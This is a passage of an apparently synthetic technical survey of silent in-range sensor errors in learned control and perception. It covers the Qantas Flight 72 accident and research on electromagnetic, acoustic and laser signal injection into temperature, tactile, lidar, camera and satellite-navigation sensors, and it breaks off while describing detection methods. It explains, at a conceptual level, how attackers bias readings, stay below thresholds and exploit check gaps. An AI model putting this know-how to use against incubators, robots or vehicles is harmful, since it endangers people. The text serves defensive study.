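# Silent In-Range Sensor Errors in Learned Control and Perception Under Deliberate Interference

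## What a silent in-range sensor error is

A silent in-range sensor error is a reading that is within the sensor's legal range, arrives on time and is marked valid, but differs from the true value by more than the sensor's specified noise. The error cannot be detected from the reading alone. For example, a gyroscope might report a slow turn while its drone hovers still, or an airspeed sensor might report 250 knots on an aircraft flying at 270.

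These errors matter most in machines that act on sensor readings with no person in between, such as drones, walking robots and the flight controls of airliners. Worn parts, design flaws and adversaries can all cause them. An adversary can use signal injection, which means adding a false signal to a sensor by physical means such as radio waves, sound or light, without touching its software. Engineers call this intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI) when it uses radio-frequency energy that wires and circuits pick up like antennas. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey, lists microphones, gyroscopes, touchscreens and pressure sensors among the devices into which researchers have injected false signals.

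### From the physical world to a number

Xiao and colleagues divide a modern sensor into four main parts. A transducer turns a physical quantity into a weak electrical signal. Conditioning circuits amplify, filter and digitize that signal. A communication interface passes the result on, and a power supply powers the other three parts.

The chain on the Airbus A330 is unusually well documented because the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had to analyze it in detail after a 2008 accident. The ATSB published the results in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). The relevant reading is the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Flight computers need it to keep the aircraft from stalling.

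A small vane on the fuselage lines up with the airflow, and a transducer turns its angle into a voltage. The vane assembly has two independent electrical outputs, and the air data unit, which processes the measurements, uses the angle only if the two agree. In any sensor of this kind, an amplifier then enlarges whatever voltage reaches its input, regardless of the source. A filter removes unwanted frequencies, and an analogue-to-digital converter samples the result at regular intervals and records each sample as a whole number.

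Software in the air data unit next converts the number to degrees, corrects it for the position of the flaps and slats, and applies a range check that treats any angle below −40° or above +90° as invalid. It packs a value that passes into a 32-bit word, together with a label for the quantity, a two-bit status field and a single parity bit. The status field is the validity flag, which the unit sets to "failure warning" when its self-tests find a fault. The parity bit makes the total number of ones in the word odd, so an even count at the receiver means the word changed in transit. Other systems use a longer checksum for the same purpose. The unit sends a new angle sixteen times a second over the data bus, the shared wiring between devices. The receiver's driver, the software that reads the bus, can discard words with bad parity or an invalid flag, and a timeout can detect a source that has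 stopped sending.

Small drones use cheaper versions of the same chain. *CONFUSENSE*, a study of attacks on drone sensors by Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, points out that the serial buses between sensors and processor have no encryption or authentication. The processor therefore accepts any well-formed message, regardless of who sent it.

Nearly all of these checks examine the form of a reading. The range check removes impossible values, the timeout catches missing ones, and the parity bit catches some of those that changed in transit. The flag reports the result of the sensor's self-test. Only a comparison with another source gives evidence about whether the value is true, and only to the extent that the two sources are independent. For example, two electrical outputs from the same bent vane will agree even though both are wrong.

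### What acts on the number

In many machines, the reading goes first to a state estimator, software that combines readings with a model of motion to estimate position, speed and attitude. The usual one is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting the next state and correcting that prediction with new measurements. According to Erba and colleagues, ArduPilot, a widely used open-source drone autopilot, uses the accelerometer and gyroscope for prediction, and satellite positioning, barometer and compass for correction. The difference between a reading and its predicted value is the residual. ArduPilot switches to landing when residuals stay above a threshold for more than a second.

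A policy is the function that turns readings or estimates into actions. It may be a few lines of classical control code, but it is increasingly a trained neural network. When the raw data are images or laser scans, a perception model, also a trained network, first turns them into estimates of objects, positions or distances. A vision-language-action (VLA) model combines both stages, mapping camera images and a natural-language instruction directly to robot actions.

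Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, another survey under that label, writes the whole arrangement as three equations:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))

u(k) = π(x̂(k), r(k))

Here x is the true state of the machine at step k, u the action, w outside disturbances such as wind, y the reading and v its noise. The policy π receives the estimate x̂ and a goal r, but not x itself. The action affects the next true state, which produces the next reading. Because of this cycle, called the closed loop, a false reading also changes the true state. If a level drone receives a false reading that it is leaning left, it rolls right to correct and ends up actually leaning right. A constant bias can push the true state further off with every cycle.

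### The definition

For most purposes the measurement equation simplifies to a sum:

y = h(x) + v + b

The term h(x) is what a perfect sensor would report, v is ordinary noise, and b is the bias, the difference that a fault or an attacker adds. It may be constant or change over time. A reading y is a silent in-range error when all of the following hold:

- y lies between the sensor's legal minimum and maximum.
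- It arrives before its deadline.
- It passes the checksum or parity test and carries a valid flag.
- The size of b exceeds ε, the noise that the sensor's specification allows.

The threshold ε is a convention, and biases below it can still be harmful because, unlike noise, they do not average out over many readings. A gyroscope bias of 0.01 radians per second accumulates over a minute into a heading error of 0.6 radians, or about 34°.

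The machine receives only y. It cannot separate h(x) from b using a single reading, because that gives one equation with two unknowns. Any detection method must also use a second sensor, a prediction, or a moment when the correct answer is already known.

Aviation engineers had much of this definition by 1990. According to the ATSB, Airbus's specification for the A330's air data units required the manufacturer to estimate rates for ten kinds of wrong output. One was "limited error", a value out of tolerance but still within its defined range. Frozen output, delay and loss of transmission were listed separately. The specification also capped undetected failures, meaning wrong data that the unit did not itself detect, at 3 in 100,000 flight hours for each part of a unit. Vocabulary varies between fields. In Bulusu's scheme, a silent in-range sensor error is a fault, meaning a deviation in a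 signal. An error is the resulting deviation in the estimated state, and a failure is the breach of a safety requirement.

### What it is not

A sensor that crashes or drops out sends nothing, which is easy to notice. The A330's air data units sometimes stopped all output, a failure engineers nicknamed "dozing". The ATSB reports about 100 identified cases a year in 2008 and 2009, whose only safety effect was the loss of one of three redundant sources. A flagged fault is also manageable, because the receiver can ignore the data.

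Saturation can cause a silent in-range error. A sensor driven past its limits usually sticks at the end of its scale, as an optical sensor does under a strong laser, and a check for values at the limit will detect this. But Xiao and colleagues note that when an amplifier clips one side of an alternating signal more than the other, its output gains a constant offset. After a filter removes the rest of the signal, the remaining reading can be an ordinary mid-scale value.

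A computing fault in the processor that runs the policy is a different problem, because the readings are right and the arithmetic on them goes wrong. A deceptive object is also a separate problem. If a car brakes for a fake printed stop sign, its camera has recorded the light correctly and the mistake lies in the interpretation. Xiao and colleagues leave such physical tricks out of their survey because the tricks exploit no weakness in the sensor.

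### Hard cases

A frozen sensor keeps sending its last value. That value is correct when the sensor freezes, so b starts at zero and grows as the measured quantity moves away from it. If each copy arrives on schedule with a valid flag, the frozen value counts as a silent in-range error as soon as b exceeds ε.

Erba and colleagues tested this in ArduPilot's simulator by freezing a drone's motion data for one second, in 11 runs. The failsafe responded and landed the drone every time, but on average it responded about five seconds after the freeze began, which was four seconds after the data had recovered. By then the drone had strayed up to about 17 metres on average along one axis. In a companion test, no motion data arrived at all, and the drone crashed in all 11 runs without the failsafe ever triggering. That is a plain dropout, which falls outside the definition. The definition therefore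 covers errors that are hard to notice, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. A dropout is easy to notice only if some part of the software checks for it.

The same study shows that a sensor's range limits matter only if something enforces them. When the researchers suspended one model of motion sensor, it returned a constant acceleration of 141.53 m/s² on all three axes, which is outside its legal range. ArduPilot accepted the figure and calculated that a drone sitting on a table was flipping over. Another model's gyroscope settled on constants within 0.003 radians per second of zero, which are plausible for a hovering drone but wrong as soon as it turns. The only oddity was that these readings never varied, whereas a working gyroscope's readings always jitter a little.

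A late reading was correct at an earlier moment. If it misses its deadline, a timeout detects it. If it arrives late but within the deadline, the delay introduces a bias. For example, a position reading that is 0.1 seconds old is wrong by 3 metres on a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second. Bulusu classifies delays as timing perturbations rather than value corruptions, which makes sense when looking for causes. But the two can be identical to the policy that receives the number, so a late reading within its deadline counts as a silent in-range error whenever the resulting bias exceeds ε.

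A satellite receiver that accepts counterfeit signals has a silent in-range error, because it is meant to measure position and the position it outputs is wrong. Here h(x) is the true location and b is the distance from it to the false one. The antenna, amplifier and decoder all work correctly on a signal that is really there, just as a camera works correctly when it sees a printed fake sign. But the camera is meant to measure light, and it measures the light from the sign correctly. Bulusu also classes satellite spoofing as value corruption at the sensor. Xiao and colleagues study the physical weakness that lets a signal in, and they exclude lidar (laser ranging) spoofing because the false pulses are of the kind the sensor should receive. The definition used here is meant for whoever must act on the reading, so it has to depend on whether the reading is correct.

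Whether a sensor error is silent depends on the checks installed in the machine, not on what a person would notice. For example, interference with a camera can cover the image in coloured stripes. Any person would see the damage, but the error is silent if the machine checks only that every pixel holds a legal value and that the frame arrives on time. If the machine also had a check that recognised stripes, the same error would not be silent.

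### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers and 12 crew. One of its three air data units began sending brief false values mixed in with correct data. Two minutes later, the flight computers pitched the aircraft nose-down, hard enough to throw most of the unrestrained occupants to the ceiling. A milder pitch-down followed within three minutes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted at least 110 injured passengers and nine injured crew, 12 of them seriously hurt.

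The true angle of attack was about 2.3°, but the spikes that mattered read 50.6°. The ATSB's best explanation is that the unit's processor sometimes labelled one quantity's value as another. The bit that represents 32,768 feet in an altitude word represents 45° in an angle-of-attack word, and the bit for 4,096 feet represents 5.625°. Together, the two bits represent 36,864 feet, most of the cruising altitude, in the first word and 50.625° in the second. This match suggests a mix-up for angle of attack, and the evidence is stronger for Mach number, where 88% of the spikes corresponded exactly to the altitude at that moment. The ATSB could not establish what triggered the mix-up.

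The false angle went through every check in the chain:

| Check | How it worked | Why 50.6° passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the vane's two outputs | The unit used the angle only if both signals matched | The mix-up happened later |
| Range | The unit marked angles outside −40° to +90° as invalid | The value was inside, and the mix-up came after this step in any case |
| Validity flag | The unit marked data invalid when a self-test failed | No self-test covered this fault |
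| Parity | Receivers discarded words with an even number of ones | The unit computed the parity bit afterwards, over the false word |
| Comparison of the three units | The flight computers ignored a deviating value for 1.2 seconds, and dropped a unit that deviated for more than 1 second | Each spike was short, and a new one was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out |

The comparison of units came closest to working. For most quantities the flight computers used the middle one of the three values, so a single wild reading could not distort the result. For angle of attack they averaged units 1 and 2, because vanes 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage and in a sideslip both could be wrong, which would make the middle value wrong even if the left vane was correct. When a value deviated, the computers kept using the last good figure for 1.2 seconds, then took the next sample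 without comparing it with the others. On Flight 72 that sample included a spike of 50.6°. Averaged with the other unit's 2.3°, it gave about 26°, which the computers treated as an imminent stall. Two protective functions together moved the elevators by 10° to push the nose down, and for nearly two seconds the captain's stick had no effect.

The flight computers received the unit's air data as valid, although its inertial data was correctly flagged as invalid. The crew heard stall and overspeed warnings and at least 22 caution chimes before the first pitch-down, but they received no message before the pitch-downs to switch off the air data part of the unit.

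This was strictly a computing fault, but it belongs here because the processor where it arose was inside the sensor unit. Anything that goes wrong before the flight computers receive a reading reaches them as a sensor error.

There was no attacker, and the ATSB judged electromagnetic interference an unlikely trigger, partly because of the recorded data. Interference on the bus would have flipped bits at random, broken parity and produced meaningless labels, and the recorders showed none of these errors. That reasoning applies only to interference with the digital words. A false voltage that enters ahead of the converter is digitized and given a correct label and parity bit, just as a true voltage would be.

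The ATSB notes that, in hindsight, a tighter range check would have helped, since an A330 normally flies at an angle of attack of 1° to 10°. That check would not catch a false reading of 8°. Airbus instead redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit no longer affects it, according to the ATSB (2011) safety issue notice.

### What an attacker adds

The failure on Flight 72 required a coincidence. The processor fault is known to have occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, and there was only one case in 28 million flight hours on this aircraft family in which spikes fell far enough into the 1.2-second gap to pitch an aircraft down. Safety engineering relies on such low rates, but an adversary who knows of a gap like this can choose when to interfere instead of waiting for a coincidence. Erba and colleagues took this to an extreme with a program that learns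 to steer a drone towards a chosen point by deciding only whether to interrupt the motion sensor at each moment.

An attacker can also choose the size of the error. Random faults are often large, and simple comparisons catch large deviations. The A330's computers accepted a steady deviation below their threshold, which was reasonable because its effect on the controls was very minor. An attacker can deliberately stay below such a threshold, and Bulusu cites attacks that shape the false signal to resemble expected noise. Direction also matters, because in a closed loop errors that scatter around zero partly cancel, while small errors that are always in the same direction add up.

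Deliberate interference also undermines the assumption that sensors fail independently. Airbus knew that if two angle-of-attack values went wrong together by similar amounts, the algorithm would reject the correct third one. It accepted the risk because two such failures at once were "extremely improbable". That reasoning was sound for independent faults, but it is of little use when a common signal reaches two sensors at the same time.

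Such attacks are still not easy to carry out. Xiao and colleagues found that radio-frequency injection generally works only at short range and needs bulky, expensive equipment and prior knowledge of the target's circuits.

### Why a learned policy takes legal values at face value

Training a policy means adjusting a network until its actions score well, on average, over a large set of recorded or simulated situations. In the ordinary case, the readings in that set are accurate apart from noise, so y = h(x) + v and b is zero throughout. The network then scores best by relying fully on informative readings. Discounting its gyroscope would lower its score, so training removes any tendency to do so. When a false but in-range value arrives later, the network produces the action that suited the states in which it received similar readings during training.

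If the gyroscope indicates a turn while the leg joints move as they do in a straight walk, a network that receives both readings has enough information to detect the conflict. But the network never encountered that combination in training, so it has not learned how to respond. Bulusu argues more generally that learned components are highly sensitive to shifts away from their training data and lack the stability of classical controllers.

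Classical software can accept false readings just as readily. Flight 72's computers contained no neural network, and neither did the autopilot that accepted 141.53 m/s². But a classical design usually includes an estimator, whose residuals give some warning, and written rules that people can inspect, which is how Airbus found the 1.2-second gap. A network that maps readings straight to actions has neither unless its designers add them, though they can also include false readings in its training data.

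A small sensor error can make a robot fail. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged Go2 robot controlled by a fixed, trained policy. They added a constant 0.3 radians per second to its yaw gyroscope reading, a false turn of about 17° per second, and the robot failed to walk as commanded in all 16 runs.

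## How interference becomes a believable reading

In the simulation by Ziegler and colleagues, software created the false turn by adding a number to each gyroscope reading. An attacker outside the machine has to produce the same kind of error through circuits that engineers designed to reject outside signals. Radio interference oscillates millions or billions of times a second, while a temperature or a grip force changes over seconds or fractions of a second. A low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones, should therefore remove the interference, but it often fails because the interference has already turned into a slow signal by the time it reaches the filter.

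### Wires as antennas

A changing electromagnetic field induces a voltage in any conductor it crosses, so sensor leads, cables and the copper traces on a circuit board act as unintended antennas. Xiao and colleagues note that the effect is especially strong when the conductor is about a quarter as long as the incoming wave. A 10-centimetre lead therefore responds best to waves about 40 centimetres long. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) explains that power transfer into the circuit peaks at such a resonance. Even a modest signal can then cause a large error, though the same signal may have almost no effect slightly away from the resonance.

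Distance weakens the coupling. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter.

Where the signal enters determines what kind of error results. In *GhostTac*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a tactile sensor, the pressure-sensitive skin of a robot's fingers. They aimed interference at four points in its electronics in turn, covering the other three with foil. Interference at the sensing array, before the amplifier, produced a steady false force, the only silent in-range error in the test. Interference at the communication line, after the converter, corrupted the messages and made the sensor drop out. They found no effect at the other two points.

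### How an amplifier makes a fast signal steady

An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a constant. A real one also adds a small term that depends on the square of the input:

output = a₁x + a₂x²

Suppose that the wire picks up an oscillation x = A cos(ωt). The first term is still a fast oscillation, which the filter removes. The second term is different, because a square is never negative:

a₂A² cos²(ωt) = a₂A²/2 + (a₂A²/2) cos(2ωt)

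The part that oscillates at twice the original frequency is also easy to filter out, leaving the constant a₂A²/2. Engineers call this effect rectification. No later filter can remove the constant without also removing the slow signal that the sensor is supposed to measure.

With A = 0.2 volts and a₂ = 0.5 per volt, the constant offset is 0.5 × 0.04 / 2 = 0.01 volts, or 10 millivolts. A thermometer whose signal at this point in the circuit changes by 10 millivolts per degree Celsius will read one degree too high. The offset grows with the square of the amplitude, so doubling the amplitude makes the error four degrees.

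The squared term comes from the transistors at the amplifier's input, in which current grows exponentially with voltage. Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, give the resulting shift for a common type of transistor:

ΔI = (V/V_T)² · I/4

Here I is the transistor's normal current, V is the amplitude of the interference, and V_T is a constant of about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Interference of 5 millivolts shifts the current by about 1%, and the rest of the amplifier then enlarges that shift along with the true signal.

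In the simple formula, a₂ determines the sign of the error. In real circuits the sign can also change with frequency, because stray capacitance and inductance alter the transistor's response. When Wang and colleagues fed interference directly into a single-transistor circuit, one frequency raised the output by 0.13 volts and another lowered it by 0.27 volts. An attacker can therefore often choose whether the reading goes up or down by changing the frequency.

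The amplifier also makes the error harder to notice because it cannot follow very fast signals. It weakens what is left of the oscillation while amplifying the constant part. Tu et al. and Wang et al. both found frequencies at which the false offset was large but the remaining ripple was smaller than the circuit's ordinary noise, so the wrong voltage would look clean and steady to an engineer.

A filter placed ahead of the amplifier can help because it reduces the interference before the amplifier rectifies it. But simple filters often let very high frequencies through, and a short stretch of wire between the filter and the amplifier can pick up the interference again.

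### How sampling makes a fast signal slow

Interference can also enter when a signal is digitized. If a converter takes f_s samples a second, a signal of frequency f can produce the same samples as one of frequency |f − k·f_s|, where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. This is called aliasing, and it is why wagon wheels in films sometimes seem to turn slowly backwards. At 1,000 samples a second, an oscillation of 5,003 cycles a second produces the same samples as one of 3 cycles a second. An oscillation of 5,000 cycles a second looks like a constant, because every sample falls at the same point of the wave.

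Designers put a filter ahead of the converter to prevent this, but the filter does not help if the interference enters through the wire between the filter and the converter. Software cannot tell from the samples whether the 3-cycle signal was real.

### Temperature, current and touch

Interference mostly adds an offset to the readings of sensors that measure one slowly changing quantity. Tu and colleagues tested temperature sensors in ten products, including laboratory ovens, a 3D printer and an infant incubator. From one metre away, they could raise the incubator's skin-temperature reading by 8.5 °C or lower it by 4.3 °C.

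The incubator's alarm sounds when the skin reading differs from the chosen temperature by more than 1 °C. It fails if the false offset grows slowly. As the reading sinks, the heater warms the cabin until the reading returns to the chosen value, so the difference never exceeds 1 °C even as the real temperature rises. Under this kind of interference, the cabin air reached 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes. When interference raised the reading instead, the air fell to 29 °C, and the incubator had no alarm for a cold cabin.

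A smaller error can be more useful to an attacker than a larger one. On one unshielded temperature probe, interference lowered the reading by about 56 °C from three metres and by about 909 °C from ten centimetres. At room temperature, the larger drop gives a reading far below absolute zero, which any sensible range check would reject, while the smaller drop gives a reading that is normal for a freezer. Under the distance rule, moving thirty times closer should have multiplied the error by 900, but it multiplied it by about 16. Tu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their circuit tests, where the offset grew more slowly as the injected power increased.

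Current and voltage sensors in power equipment behave similarly. *Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (2026) models the effect of interference as a positive or negative bias added to each reading. *ReThink* (2024) reports tests on five commercial solar inverters, the devices that turn a panel's direct current into alternating current for the grid. Interfering with an inverter's internal sensors from 100 to 150 centimetres away could shut the inverter down, reduce its output or physically damage it. *ReThink* also reports producing these effects in a working microgrid.

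An offset in a tactile sensor's readings can make a robot hand grip too hard or too loosely. Wang and colleagues tested 15 tactile sensors from eight manufacturers and could shift the readings of all of them. In grasping tests, a false low force made the hand squeeze a paper cup until it deformed, and a false high force made it loosen its grip and drop a glass bottle. Both effects appeared in all ten trials. Small errors can cause these failures. With a plastic bottle, an average error of 20 grams per sensing cell was enough to cause a visible squeeze, and 7 grams per cell was enough to cause a drop. By contrast, one array reported 4.8 kilograms on every cell, or about 173 kilograms in total, which even a crude plausibility check would catch.

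### Motion sensors

The gyroscopes and accelerometers in drones and phones contain a microscopic mass on springs. The mass has a natural frequency, and sound close to that frequency makes it vibrate even when the device is still. The vibration is much faster than any real manoeuvre, but filters let some of it through, and sampling can make it look like a slow rotation. The longest range that Xiao and colleagues list for such attacks is 7.7 metres, and the attacker must know the sensor's natural frequency.

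Radio waves seldom affect the inside of these chips. Xiao and colleagues suppose that the internal conductors, a few thousandths of a millimetre across, are too small to act as antennas at ordinary radio frequencies. Attackers have instead targeted the wires that carry the chips' digital output. This usually corrupts, drops or freezes the data, as in the drone experiments by Erba and colleagues, rather than producing a false rotation of a chosen size.

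Light, like sound, can produce false readings in a sensor that wasn't designed to detect it. Xiao and colleagues also cite work in which a laser beam of varying brightness, aimed from up to 25 metres away, produced false speech in a microphone.

### Cameras

How interference changes an image depends on the type of camera chip. In older CCD chips, researchers have controlled individual pixels precisely enough to insert objects that were not there. The CMOS chips in most current cameras are harder to manipulate. The effect most often reported for them is purple stripes, which appear when interference destroys some of the data packets on the camera's cable and rows of the image go missing. A machine can detect this loss by counting packets or rows.

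Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, found an effect on a CMOS camera that involves no lost packets. Semi-transparent red, green and blue bands appeared across the picture, with the scene still visible beneath them. Every row arrived and every pixel held a legal value. The researchers could make the bands denser or sparser but did not show that they could draw a chosen shape. (Many chips have some pixels under an opaque cover that should always read black, and colour in those pixels would give the interference away.)

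To measure how the interference affects object detection, the researchers showed street scenes on a 4K display and recorded them with a small 5-megapixel camera, with and without interference from an antenna about five centimetres from the camera's cable. They labelled the people, vehicles and traffic lights in 93 scenes and ran six object detectors on the images. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct.

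| Detector | Recall, clean | Recall, interference | Precision, clean | Precision, interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5nu | 0.719 | 0.513 | 0.753 | 0.628 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.750 | 0.555 | 0.736 | 0.810 |
| YOLOv10n | 0.774 | 0.607 | 0.745 | 0.667 |
| YOLO11n | 0.709 | 0.550 | 0.784 | 0.678 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.501 | 0.492 |
| DETR | 0.745 | 0.702 | 0.307 | 0.284 |

The four small, fast YOLO models missed many more objects under interference. Their recall fell by 0.16 to 0.21, while the two larger models lost less than 0.05. YOLOv8n's precision rose even though it missed almost half of the objects, so monitoring a detector by its precision can hide this failure. Six detectors are too few to tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference in recall. The results are also limited because the camera filmed a screen rather than a street.

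### Lidar

A lidar sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. It calculates distance as R = c(t₁ − t₀)/2, where c is the speed of light, t₀ is the time the pulse leaves and t₁ is the time its echo returns. A timing error of less than a billionth of a second changes the measured distance by ten centimetres, so slightly distorting the echo's peak is enough to move a point.

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, exposed five commercial lidars to radio interference, three of them rotating models and two with microscopic moving mirrors. They observed four effects:

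| Effect | How it arises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted points | Interference distorts the echo's peak | Errors up to about 10 cm, on four of five models |
| Missing points | Interference overwhelms the receiver or triggers the lidar's fault handling | All five models, with every point gone on two and some gone on three |
| Shutdown | Interference corrupts the motor-speed reading | Two models, and the lidar needs a manual restart |
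| False points | Timed bursts imitate echoes | Both models tested, including a false pedestrian shape |

Interference injected more than 16,000 false points into the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating lidar that many researchers use, while earlier laser attacks injected at most about 3,000. Aliasing was also clear in this lidar. The interference was too fast for the lidar's converter to sample accurately, and a tiny change in the interference frequency turned a smooth wave of distance errors into apparently random scatter.

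The missing points had two causes, which Jin and colleagues separated by slowly turning the interference down. At some frequencies the points came back gradually, as expected if the interference had been drowning out the echoes. At others they all came back at once, because the interference had been affecting the sensors that monitor the lidar itself. One internal temperature reading, which should have been about 40 °C, swung between −200 °C and 150 °C, so the fault-handling software treated the points as invalid. The shutdown had a similar cause. The reported motor speed fell from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute, and the lidar switched itself off as it would after a serious breakdown.

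In these cases the lidar's diagnostic data showed that something was wrong, so they are not silent errors in the strict sense. But a car's perception model that receives only the points may treat a gap in those points as empty road.

The effects that were hardest to notice did the least damage. Jin and colleagues added random distance errors of up to 10 centimetres to a public driving dataset and ran five detection models on it. All five kept more than 92% of their normal average precision, and those combining lidar with a camera generally did better than those using lidar alone.

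Missing points were much more serious. Outdoors, the researchers could hide a parked car from a detection model with the antenna up to 5.5 metres from the lidar. They also put the lidar on a car moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour. When the attackers' car drove close to it, the detector missed the attackers' car in 436 of 500 frames. When the attackers waited at the roadside within 4 metres while the other car turned, the detector missed their car in 167 of 200 frames. These moving tests used a frequency at which the points had earlier come back all at once, which suggests the fault handler was involved, so a vehicle that read the lidar's diagnostics would probably have had a warning. Jin and colleagues did not test a commercial self-driving car.

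### How much control the attacker has

*Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 80 publications, divides attacks into those that disrupt a system and those that control it. For sensor readings, a level between the two is also useful, in which the attacker can choose the direction of a bias but can set its size only approximately.

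| Control over the value | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Disruption: the reading is missing or erratic | 13 of 15 tactile sensors (Wang and colleagues); lidar shutdown (Jin and colleagues) |
| Crude bias: the reading is wrong in a roughly known way | Incubator skin temperature (Tu and colleagues); inverter currents and voltages (*ReThink*); coloured bands (Zhang and colleagues); shifted lidar points (Jin and colleagues) |
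| Chosen value: the reading follows the attacker's design | A temperature trace that spells "HI" (Tu and colleagues); false forces and false slips (Wang and colleagues); a false pedestrian (Jin and colleagues) |

An attacker can turn a bias into a chosen value by varying the interference amplitude A over time. The offset is a₂A²/2, so the reading follows slow changes in A. In sensors that scan points one after another, such as tactile arrays and lidars, the attacker must also time the signal to the scan to choose where the false value appears.

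Making a sensor report a chosen value is harder than the demonstrations might suggest. Jiang and colleagues point out that in almost all controlling attacks, the attacker can watch the sensor's output while adjusting the signal. Without seeing the output, an attacker who knows that a certain signal raises a certain sensor model's reading may not know by how much. The coupling also changes with distance, angle and position, so these attacks often work only on a stationary target. For most attacks from a distance, a crude bias is therefore a more realistic assumption than a chosen value.

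### From a steering sensor to a driving failure

Crude interference can be enough to cause an accident. In *Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software to Low-Level Sensor Cyber Attacks*, Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues (2025) traced an error from a steering-angle sensor through the driving software of a real autonomous vehicle. They connected a mathematical model of the sensor to that software and ran more than 1,000 simulations of driving straight ahead, overtaking and turning left at an intersection. The simulated attack added noise to the sensor reading for 10 or 20 metres of travel, at strengths from 0.01 to 0.2 on the study's scale, rather than setting the steering angle to a particular value.

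Without noise, the car completed every run. On the straight road it also coped with the weakest noise, but with the strongest noise over 20 metres it failed to finish 42% of its runs, and its largest sideways deviation grew from 0.1 to 8.2 metres. When the car was overtaking, even the weakest noise caused 7% of runs to fail. The strongest caused 33% to fail, and the car drove onto the pavement in 23% of runs and hit another vehicle in 7%. At the intersection, the failure rate rose from 8% with the weakest noise to 25% with the strongest.

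The error grew as it moved up through the software. The noisy angle made the steering controller correct back and forth, so the car weaved. The localization software, which finds the car's position by matching laser scans to a map, then lost the position or jumped to a wrong one. The planner used that position to calculate that the car was off its path and switched to a new path, sometimes in the middle of a manoeuvre. The fault now looked like a planning problem, and an engineer looking only at the planner's decisions would have had trouble tracing it to the steering column.

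The study shows how an error spreads but doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause it. Roberts and colleagues simulated both the interference and the car, and they did not base the noise levels on measurements from a real steering sensor.

### Do laboratory results carry over?

Almost all of this research took place in laboratories, at short range and with targets that the attackers had studied beforehand. The objection to the short range is largely right, and both Jiang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues agree with it. Researchers often write that a stronger amplifier or a better antenna would extend the distance, but Jiang and colleagues note that such claims remain largely untested. The reported distances are also hard to compare because each group uses different equipment and its own criterion for success.

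Some attacks work from several metres away. Wang and colleagues made a robot hand squeeze a bottle from three metres away, and in further tests they did so through a window, a wooden door and a wall. In the study by Tu and colleagues, the greatest distance at which interference could shift a product's reading by half a degree ranged from 25 centimetres to 16 metres, though the upper figure is extrapolated because their room was too small to test it. A range of a few metres is enough in a hospital ward, a warehouse or a queue at a traffic light, though it is not much on a motorway. Cost is also less of an obstacle than it once was. Jin and colleagues reproduced three of their four lidar effects with equipment that cost less than $200.

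There is much weaker evidence for another version of the objection, that good engineering already prevents these errors. Manufacturers have to test most electronic products for electromagnetic compatibility, the ability to keep working near other equipment without disturbing it. Commercial lidars undergo rigorous tests of this kind, yet Jin and colleagues affected all five they tested. The solar inverters had compatibility protections too. The incubator had aluminium panels, but its control panel, sensor sockets and air holes left openings for the signal.

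Jiang and colleagues argue that this does not mean the products were badly made. Compatibility engineering balances protection against cost, size and performance, which leaves some parts of a circuit less protected than others. The tests also cover only certain frequencies, as Xiao and colleagues note. They represent interference that a product is likely to meet by chance, whereas an attacker can search for the frequency at which a particular wire resonates. Better design still helps, since one of the five lidars showed no shifted points and the shutdown affected only two older models.

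### Satellite navigation in the field

Satellite navigation is the area where false signals already affect large numbers of machines in normal use. Satellite signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a transmitter many kilometres away can overpower them. The receiver also has an antenna built for these signals, so the attacker does not need an accidental one.

In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the International Air Transport Association (IATA) published a joint plan to deal with this interference. According to IATA's flight data, the number of GPS signal losses on aircraft rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Most of these losses are dropouts, which a receiver can report, but spoofing with counterfeit signals is silent. In 2024 OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight operations staff, estimated that the number of flights affected by spoofing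 rose from about 300 a day in January to about 1,500 a day by August. Crews described maps that showed the aircraft in the wrong place and warnings at cruising altitude to pull up from terrain.

These figures show that people inject false signals outside the laboratory, and that certified aircraft systems accept them. They are weak evidence of how often anyone attacks sensor wiring, because that wiring is not designed to receive outside signals and attacks on it work over metres instead of kilometres.

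## Testing a sensor against a value already known

If a camera pixel jumps from 40 to 90, the cause could be interference or a passing headlight, and we can't tell which from the reading alone. But for some sensors, the true value h(x) is known in advance for part of the sensor or at certain moments. Subtracting h(x) from the reading then leaves only noise and bias.

A reference channel is a part of a sensor whose correct output is already known. It must meet two conditions. First, the quantity that the sensor measures must not reach it, because its correct output would then depend on the scene. Second, interference must reach it about as strongly as it reaches the rest of the sensor, or an attacker could corrupt the measurement without affecting the reference. Most of the disagreement about these methods concerns the second condition.

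### Camera pixels that never see light

Many camera chips have a few columns of covered pixels that are otherwise identical to the rest. These pixels read slightly above zero because heat and the electronics add some signal even in the dark, and the camera uses this level to correct the picture.

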